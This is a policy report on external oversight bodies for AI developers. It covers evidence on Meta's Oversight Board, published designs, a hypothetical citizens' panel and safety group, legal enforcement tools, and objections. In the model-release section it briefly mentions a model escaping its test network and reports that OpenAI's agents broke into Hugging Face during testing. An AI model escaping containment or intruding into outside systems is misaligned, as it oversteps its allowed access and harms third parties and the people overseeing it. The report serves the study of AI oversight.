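The result on outside groups is fairly persuasive because Meta got faster while receiving four times as much material. The "shaheed" study is weaker than the Iranian one because it compares different months. The breast cancer figure of 2,500 is hard to interpret because Meta would not say how many such posts it removed in total, so it could be most of the problem or a tiny part of it.

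### Outside evaluations

Independent researchers have mostly studied the Board's rulings and reasoning. In a 2024 article covering the first 39 cases, Douek found that the Board ordered Meta to restore a post in all but three of the cases where it overturned the company, and that it had wanted a post taken down only eight times in total. Whether someone calls that a success could depend on whether they think Meta censors too much or leaves up too much abuse. Measuring influence shows how far a body moved the company, but people still have to decide whether it moved in the right direction.

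She also points out that nobody has published how often Meta applies a ruling to identical posts. A decision about one video might affect that video alone or 50,000 copies of it.

A former member of Meta's content policy team studied more than 100 Oversight Board cases for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. According to the institute's *New Report Analyzing Meta’s Oversight Board Finds Mixed Impact Advancing Free Expression*, about 60% of the cases that set general norms expanded free expression and 40% restricted it. The Board allowed 90% of the posts that the author classed as left-leaning and 41% of those classed as right-leaning.

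The gap between 90% and 41% is large, but it does not establish bias. The Board picks a few cases from hundreds of thousands of appeals, and the right-leaning posts it picked may have been more abusive than the left-leaning ones. One person's judgment of what counts as left or right could also affect the result. In a fairer test, people who do not know the Board's decisions would first match posts by severity.

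Neither evaluation estimates what Meta would have done without the Board. Researchers had a comparison group when they studied German worker directors, but there is only one Meta and one Oversight Board, so they have no comparison group here unless someone builds one into the process.

### Measures for an AI developer

An AI developer that set up an oversight body could collect much better evidence from the start. Six measures seem worth having, and a company or the body itself could game any of them:

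| Measure | How someone could game it | A partial defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public log of advice and answers | The body pads it with easy requests, or the company marks unfinished work complete | Agree on a test of completion in advance and let someone else apply it |
| Management's position before the advice | Executives pretend to favour a worse option so that they can appear to change their minds | Check it against launch plans and internal messages |
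| Decisions delayed or reversed | The company announces an unrealistic date and then "delays" | Use the date in internal plans |
| Time to answer | Fast replies with no content | Count only answers that give a decision and reasons |
| Costly advice followed | The company exaggerates what the advice cost | Estimate the cost before the company decides |
| Share of major decisions the body saw in advance | The company splits a major decision into minor ones | Let outsiders list the year's biggest decisions afterwards |

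The log is the easiest place to begin. Shiffman and colleagues describe a sensible way to grade the company's replies by checking whether each one covers the whole recommendation, gives a timetable and commits to a specific action. They found that 53% of Meta's first replies got only the middle grade because they lacked a timetable. The Board also learned to ask for one change at a time and to say what would count as finishing it. This makes progress easier to check, but splitting one request into five also gives the Board four more chances to report a success.

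When a developer is about to release a model, answering before the release matters more than answering quickly. A company could always reply within 60 days but still launch the model on day 10, before replying. The log should therefore record how often the company answered before it acted.

#### Recording what management would have done

The most informative measure is a record of management's position before the body gives its advice. Executives would write down their options and how likely they are to choose each one, then give the record to an outside auditor. For a new model, they might put a 70% chance on releasing it in March as planned, 20% on waiting for more tests and 10% on cancelling it.

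Suppose the company does this for 20 decisions. Executives estimate, on average, a 30% chance that the company will choose the option the body later recommends. The company ends up choosing that option in 12 of the 20 decisions, or 60%. The formula above then gives an estimated influence of 30 percentage points.

Such a record would have helped in assessing OpenAI's decision to shelve ChatGPT's adult mode after its advisers, investors and staff had all objected. It would have shown how committed executives were to the feature just before they heard from the council. To separate the council's effect from that of the investors, executives would also have had to update their estimates after each conversation, so the method works best when the company decides soon after receiving the advice.

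Executives who want the body to look powerful could say they were unlikely to choose the careful option when they had already decided on it. One way to check is to have them also forecast their choices in decisions that the body never reviews. If they choose options they rated 30% likely about 30% of the time, their forecasts are probably honest.

A developer could choose by lottery which proposed changes to its behaviour rules go to the body before taking effect. The changes that skipped review would serve as a comparison group. With 20 changes in each group, a difference of less than about 30 percentage points could easily be due to chance, so detecting anything but a large effect would take a year or two. It would also be reckless to let dangerous releases skip review for an experiment. Skipping review is easier to accept for a rule on how a model should discuss abortion, for example,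 because the company can change the rule later.

#### Reversals and costs

Delays and reversals are the most visible signs of influence, but a low number could mean either that the body has little influence or that managers drop plans they expect it to oppose before anyone outside hears about them. COMSAT's managers may have done this with George Meany on the board. An auditor could find some of these cases by interviewing product teams about which proposals they changed or abandoned because they expected objections, though people's memories of their own motives are unreliable.

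Whether a company follows advice that requires a sacrifice is probably the hardest measure to fake. An AI developer could have to accept weeks of delay, lose sales or use computing time for extra safety tests. Someone other than the executives should estimate the sacrifice beforehand, since a company that has followed advice has an incentive to exaggerate what it gave up.

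## Designing a body for an AI developer: proposals, choices and objections

An AI developer that wanted to give outsiders an ongoing say in its decisions could start from several published designs. Some would create a body for one company and others a body for the whole industry, and they differ on whether its members should be experts or ordinary people. Most don't specify what happens in hard cases, such as when the body misses a deadline.

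### Proposals for a single company

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an AI ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions (including whether they bind the company) and its resources. They mostly compare options, but they have some clear preferences. They would often have a special committee pick the first members, because a bad start can destroy a board. They think removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct. They also warn that procedural rules can determine whether a board acts. A board that needs a very large majority will often do nothing, and one that can meet only when the company asks cannot respond to an emergency.

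The legal structure affects most other choices. An internal board of employees gets information easily, but senior managers can disband it. An external board is a separate legal entity, so it can sign a contract with the company, and it could serve several companies. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept such a strong commitment.

Yoshino and Lemos, who sit on Meta's Oversight Board, set out minimum conditions for an independent body. It should have irrevocable funding, members from around the world, and fixed, staggered terms that end early only for cause. It should publish its reasons and have a duty to act. The company should respond publicly to both the body's binding decisions and its recommendations. They also want the body to judge the company against standards that the company cannot change for convenience, such as human rights law. Their list omits a right to information,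 which is surprising because Meta has withheld information from their own board.

Another founding member of that board argues in Just Security that an AI developer's oversight body should also have a mandate to give guidance on new risks before anyone has been harmed, because a body that only hears individual cases is too slow for AI.

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) proposes giving ordinary people a much more direct role through a council of 100 randomly selected Americans. After a three-month briefing, they would serve for two years and choose three constitutions, or sets of behaviour rules, from a pool. Developers, research organisations and any member of the public with 100,000 signatures could submit candidates. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would analyse the submissions and evaluate how models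 trained on each one perform. A developer could decline to adopt any of the three chosen constitutions, but it would lose access to federal contracts that require one of them.

This would give the council leverage without banning anything. But its members would choose among submitted rules rather than write their own, so a lot would depend on which rules were submitted. If three large developers submitted their existing rules and the council picked those three, nothing would change. CAISI would probably also help compile the briefing materials, which would give a government with strong views a chance to influence members before they vote. And the council would represent only Americans.

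In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore suggests that developers use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should not do. Online discussions and then citizens' assemblies would revise the results. She asks Anthropic to open the next revision of Claude's constitution to the public in this way. She accepts that the first stage would have limited legitimacy, partly because the models that summarise people's answers have values of their own, in some cases more individualist than those of any society.

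Yoshua Bengio makes the simplest suggestion. The Corporate Governance Institute's *Boards of AI companies* quotes him as wanting "an inclusive set of people" on developers' boards, who could see what is going on and act differently from regulators. They would have good access to information, but like the directors the US President appointed to COMSAT's board, they could be outvoted every time.

### A FINRA for AI

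The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The industry pays for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Its board would include independent technical experts and open-source developers.

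Under Demis Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first voluntarily submit their models for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026).

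Other chief executives prefer different oversight bodies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that can itself block a release, while Sam Altman wants an American-led international forum that certifies countries and companies.

The government's version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies on a standards body. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight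 and hoped to launch by early 2027.

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of that story by 李, adds that the new authority would support outside testing, write rules for reporting incidents, and accredit auditors. The organisers had not decided whether it would run its own tests or who could join. They were discussing several well-known people for senior posts, including Paul Christiano, but had not yet approached all of them. Christiano was one of Anthropic's first trustees, sits on the board of OpenAI's Foundation and advises CAISI. He might do the job very well, but his roles show how few people both the developers and the government turn to.

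None of the published plans for this authority mentions seats for the public. FINRA has more "public governors" than industry representatives, but a public governor is only someone without significant business ties to the industry, not a representative of the public. Investors do not choose these governors and cannot remove them.

Even that independence can fade. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe a worry about "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest change over time and the board loses sight of the public's priorities. For example, a retired official might join with no ties to AI and later start advising a fund that invests in it. They would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest organisations. Somebody would then have to decide which organisations qualify, a problem the Forest Stewardship Council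 has also faced.

A lottery is one way to avoid this problem. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, in *Democratising AI* (2023), raised the idea of a board chosen directly or indirectly by lottery (sortition). In the indirect version, a randomly chosen panel could interview ten candidates over a weekend and give the public seats to three of them. A later panel could decide whether to renew their terms, which would make them accountable to people outside the industry.

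The main proposals compare like this:

| Proposal | Members | Powers | Funding | Access to information | Legal backing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethics board (Schuett and colleagues) | First members picked by the company or a special committee | From advice to a veto | The company, as at Axon and Meta | Easier for an internal board | A contract, if the board is external |
| Independent body (Yoshino and Lemos) | Global, with fixed terms | Some binding decisions, some advice | Irrevocable | Not among the minimum conditions | The company's own commitment |
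| Constitution council (Frazier) | 100 Americans, by lottery | Chooses three sets of rules | Not specified | Three-month briefing and CAISI's analysis | Conditions in federal contracts |
| Public directors (Bengio) | Members of the public | One vote each on the board | Not specified | The same as other directors | Company law |
| Standards body (Hassabis) | Mostly independent, including technical experts | Tests models, and could later keep them off the US market | AI developers | Models up to 30 days before release | Federal oversight |
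| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Undecided | Sets standards; no enforcement powers announced | AI developers | Undecided | None so far |

### One design, three decisions

The hypothetical design below combines parts of these proposals for a single developer with seven directors. The numbers are only reasonable starting points. The developer sets up one oversight body with two groups in it:

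- **A citizens' panel** of 40 people, picked by lottery from the developer's users and from other people its models affect. Members serve for a year, and half of them leave every six months.
- **A safety group** of seven specialists with staggered terms and, where they need it, security clearance. Universities and public-interest organisations draw up a shortlist, and the citizens' panel chooses from it.

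| | Changing the behaviour rules | Releasing a model | Weakening the safety policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reviews it | Citizens' panel | Safety group | Both |
| Trigger | A change in how models treat some type of request | A model more capable than the last one reviewed, or wider access to a dangerous one, including inside the company | Any edit that removes, narrows or postpones a promise |
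| What they see | Old and new rules, sample answers under each, and arguments on both sides | Every test result the executives have, the model itself, and objections from staff | Both texts, the company's reasons, evidence about competitors, and the releases affected |
| Deadline | 45 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| If they say nothing | The change takes effect | The company's directors must vote before the release | The old policy stays |
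| Vote | 27 of 40 to block | 4 of 7 to delay by 30 days, 5 of 7 to block | 21 of 40 and 4 of 7 to approve |
| Company override | 4 of 7 directors, with published reasons | 5 of 7 directors, with a public notice within a day | 5 of 7 directors, after 90 days' public notice |

#### A change to the behaviour rules

Suppose the company wants its chatbot to write erotica for verified adults, as OpenAI did. The panel receives the proposed rule and 50 pairs of sample answers. On the first weekend it hears from psychologists, parents and adults who want the feature, and on the second it votes.

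A panel chosen by lottery suits this decision because the question is largely about values, anyone can understand the sample answers, and none of the material has to be secret. The company can also reverse the rule later if it turns out badly, so silence can count as consent and a bare majority of directors can override the panel.

The panel needs 27 of its 40 votes to block a change because a small random group can differ from the public. If the public were evenly split, 21 or more of 40 randomly chosen people would object about 44% of the time, so a simple majority rule would often block a change by chance. At least 27 would object only about 2% of the time. If three quarters of the public objected, the panel would reach 27 votes about 90% of the time. These figures assume that members vote independently, but their votes are not fully independent after two weekends of discussion.

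A developer might make hundreds of small edits to its rules a year, far more than 40 part-time members could discuss. Staff could publish a list of the edits they consider minor, and any eight panel members could require a full review of any edit on the list. The company could immediately change a rule that was causing harm, but the change would lapse after 60 days unless the panel had been able to vote on it.

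#### A model release

Forty randomly chosen people are poorly suited to reviewing a release. The evidence might include a working attack on a hospital network, and a large panel with new members every six months would probably leak it. Interpreting the test results also takes skill, and there is no time to train members in cybersecurity.

Seven specialists with security clearance could see everything, but they would still need a way to report to the public. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three tiers of disclosure for their industry-wide body, and the same tiers would work here. The public would get an unclassified rating, the developer would get confidential findings, and only people with clearance would get classified details of what the model can do.

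Suppose the safety group finds on the third day that the model can escape from its test network. Four members vote for a 30-day delay, the company fixes the network, and the group tests the model again. The review also has to cover use inside the company, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing.

A rule on what happens if the group does not respond is harder to write here, because treating silence as consent would let executives send an incomplete file and wait for the time limit to pass, while treating it as refusal would let the group block a model by not turning up. Passing the decision to the company's directors when the group does not respond in time avoids both problems. The time limit should start only when the file is complete, and the group should have two days to say what is missing, so that it cannot stall by asking for another document every week.

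Schuett and colleagues mention an override that lets the company's directors reverse an ethics board's decision if they reach the same majority as the ethics board. A block takes five votes out of seven in the safety group, so on a board of seven, five directors would have to vote to reverse it, and any three could prevent the reversal. At Anthropic, with all seats filled, the three directors not chosen by the trust would need the support of at least two of the four who are.

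#### A weaker safety policy

A change to the safety policy raises a technical question about how much danger it adds and a question of values about whether the public should have to accept that danger. The safety group would therefore publish an assessment, and the citizens' panel would vote after reading it. Because a company will rarely say that its own change weakens the policy, the safety group would also decide which edits do so, working from a marked-up copy of the whole document.

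When Anthropic decided in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause, this design would have required it to show its evidence about competitors and wait up to 60 days, with the promise still in force. The company might well have won approval, but the two groups might instead have asked for something narrower, such as suspending the promise only while a named rival had a model of similar ability.

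If the body does not respond, the old policy stays in place, because the company would otherwise gain by delaying the review. The 90-day notice for an override similarly stops executives from rewriting the policy in the same week that a profitable model fails to meet it.

### What a contract, charter, trust and statute can enforce

These rules would achieve little if the developer could drop them after a bad quarter. It could use several legal tools to bind itself, each of which protects different parts of the design.

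**A contract** suits detailed promises, such as deadlines and access to documents. The oversight body has to be a separate legal entity to sign one. Nguyen and colleagues would put several years of funding and access to models in the same agreement, so that a developer cannot quietly withdraw either. But Schuett and colleagues point out that a contract cannot force a company to follow the body's decisions, and that at worst the company would have to pay damages for breaking it. Those damages might be tiny, because the body itself loses no money when a developer releases a dangerous model. The contract could set a sum in advance, payable to a charity, though American courts often refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment.

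**A charter**, the company's founding legal document, can go further by limiting what directors may do, such as by requiring the body's consent for a release or a policy change. The company could also give the body a special share, as Anthropic did for its trust, and require that share's vote to change those clauses. As a stockholder, the body could ask a court to stop a breach. Getting a court order takes days at best, which is too slow if the company has already published a model's weights for anyone to download. Existing shareholders would also have to agree to the clauses.

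**A trust** is the best place for the money and the special share. The trustees must use both for the trust's purpose, and the company cannot take either back. But the trust does not bind the developer, so it cannot make the developer hand over test results. The founding document should name an independent person who can sue trustees for neglecting their duties, because a purpose trust has no ordinary beneficiaries to do so.

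**A statute** can bind developers that never agreed to oversight. It can protect whistleblowers, fine developers, order them to stop and compel them to give inspectors access. The British parliamentary report *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) covers most of these powers and identifies gaps in the law on access to models, independent verification, evidence before release and the power to stop.

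American law poses particular problems for a FINRA-style body. According to Fortune (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency that Congress has explicitly authorised to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them, so supervision by any other agency might need a new law. The Constitution also limits how much public power a private body can exercise. A separate paper by Frazier, introduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), examines whether a FINRA for AI would survive a challenge on such grounds.

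Frazier's citizens' council avoids some of this by relying on the government's power as a customer. A developer that disliked the council's choices could give up its government contracts. For the same reason, the council would have little power over a developer that sells mostly to consumers.

### Objections and replies

#### Secrets and speed

Outsiders who see unreleased models could leak them. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every developer's systems would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A body that oversees one company is a smaller target, and its safety group could work on the company's premises without holding a copy of the model. The citizens' panel would see no secrets.

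With this protection, however, the public would have to trust what the safety group says about the most dangerous models. A government could also keep someone off the group by refusing clearance. Foreigners would find clearance hardest to get, so the group would probably be least international when dealing with risks that affect the whole world.

Most executives worry more about delay, because rivals may release several models while the body holds a few meetings. But the safety group can start work while the company is still running its own tests, so a 14-day review might add only a few days to the schedule. Hassabis, who runs a developer, suggested giving outside testers up to 30 days. The company should be able to release an urgent security fix immediately and explain afterwards. The 45-day and 60-day reviews cover decisions that are rarely urgent.

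#### Expertise and directors' duties

The Corporate Governance Institute expects that members of the public on an AI company's board could create practical problems and seem a nuisance to other directors before bringing any benefit. This is a fair objection for a board that also has to discuss debt and executive pay, but it applies much less to a panel that has two weekends to consider one question and a set of sample answers.

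Finding seven suitable specialists may be harder than finding 40 suitable citizens. Nguyen and colleagues point out that expertise in testing advanced models has moved into private companies, so many candidates will own a developer's stock or hope to work for one. The body could require members to sell their stock and not to work for a developer for two years after they leave. It would then have to pay them properly. Axon paid its ethics board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting. That is enough for occasional advice, but not for someone who must be ready to review a model within two weeks.

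Lawyers will object that directors have a duty to use their own judgment and cannot promise to obey outsiders. Schuett and colleagues agree that the law may limit how much power a company can transfer to an ethics board. The overrides are the best answer, because they leave the final decision with the directors, who only have to reach a larger majority and publish their reasons. A public benefit corporation also gives directors more room to accept a costly delay. However, published reasons can become evidence in a lawsuit, so the company's lawyers will try to make them as bland as possible. The body should therefore be able to publish its own account next to them.

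#### Capture and borrowed legitimacy

A company that pays for its own oversight may end up with a lenient overseer. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded evaluators to the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, collected fees from the companies whose debt they rated.

Paying in advance removes much of the pressure. In 2024, Meta promised its Oversight Board at least $30 million a year. Six years at that minimum would cost $180 million, or about 0.2% of what Anthropic raised in its stock market listing. The founding member who wrote in Just Security would have the whole industry pay into a public-interest fund, so that no single company could cut off the money. But companies with a shared interest in light oversight could still underfund it. The same few specialists might also move between developers and the body for years. Choosing the citizens' panel by lottery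 protects it from that movement, as long as the company does not run the draw.

A subtler danger is that the body works as advertising, which Frazier calls "participation washing". A company could put photographs of 40 citizens on its website and override them every time. Publishing each override would make this embarrassing but wouldn't prevent it.

The members could also have the right to suspend the body's work, with its funding intact, if the company withheld evidence or overrode them three times in two years. They would publish their reasons and return only when the company had fixed the problem. This would be a stronger threat than resignation, because the company could not replace them with more compliant members.

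Outsiders should be able to raise questions too. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that public contestability is crucial when companies design such arrangements. A petition could put an existing behaviour rule before the panel even if the company had no plans to change it. The petition threshold should be a share of users, because a fixed number becomes trivial to reach as a company grows, as happened at Facebook.

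#### Competitors without such a body

If one developer waits 30 days and a less careful competitor does not, the first may lose customers and the public may get the competitor's model first, in which case the delay has made nobody safer. This is a good argument against a body that could never take competitors into account, and it is why the safety group sees evidence about them and the directors can override the group. The argument is weaker for behaviour rules, because a developer is unlikely to fall behind in building advanced AI by spending 45 days on how its chatbot discusses abortion.

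It would help more if several developers signed contracts with the same external board, as Schuett and colleagues suggest, because none of them would then be alone in waiting. However, competitors that agree to hold back products may be breaking antitrust law. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, reports that developers call this law the biggest obstacle to coordinating on safety. A voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September appears to approve regular meetings on safety standards, but Austin thinks the administration could still use antitrust law against a slowdown it disliked. A shared board that reviewed each company separately would probably be legally safer than a meeting where rivals discussed launch dates.

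A shared body could also protect the largest developers from competition. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, and Axios notes that startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. A threshold based on what a model can do would exempt most small developers.

#### Displacing democratic law

Politicians may treat a respectable private body as a reason not to legislate, and companies may encourage them. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, concludes from finance that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Austin adds that self-regulation at FINRA works only because the SEC stands behind it, and the new Standards Authority for Frontier AI has no equivalent regulator behind it. The public seems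 to want more than self-regulation. In a poll Austin cites, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development.

Yoshino and Lemos reply that law is necessary but slow, and that somebody has to respond to new models in the meantime. This is reasonable if the private arrangement makes later legislation easier. The contract could state that any law takes priority, and that the safety group's powers pass to a public regulator once one has equivalent powers. The body could also give legislators several years of records of which reviews worked and how often the company overrode them.

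A developer might still point to its oversight body when lobbying against a strict bill. Members should therefore be free to testify to legislators about what the body cannot do.
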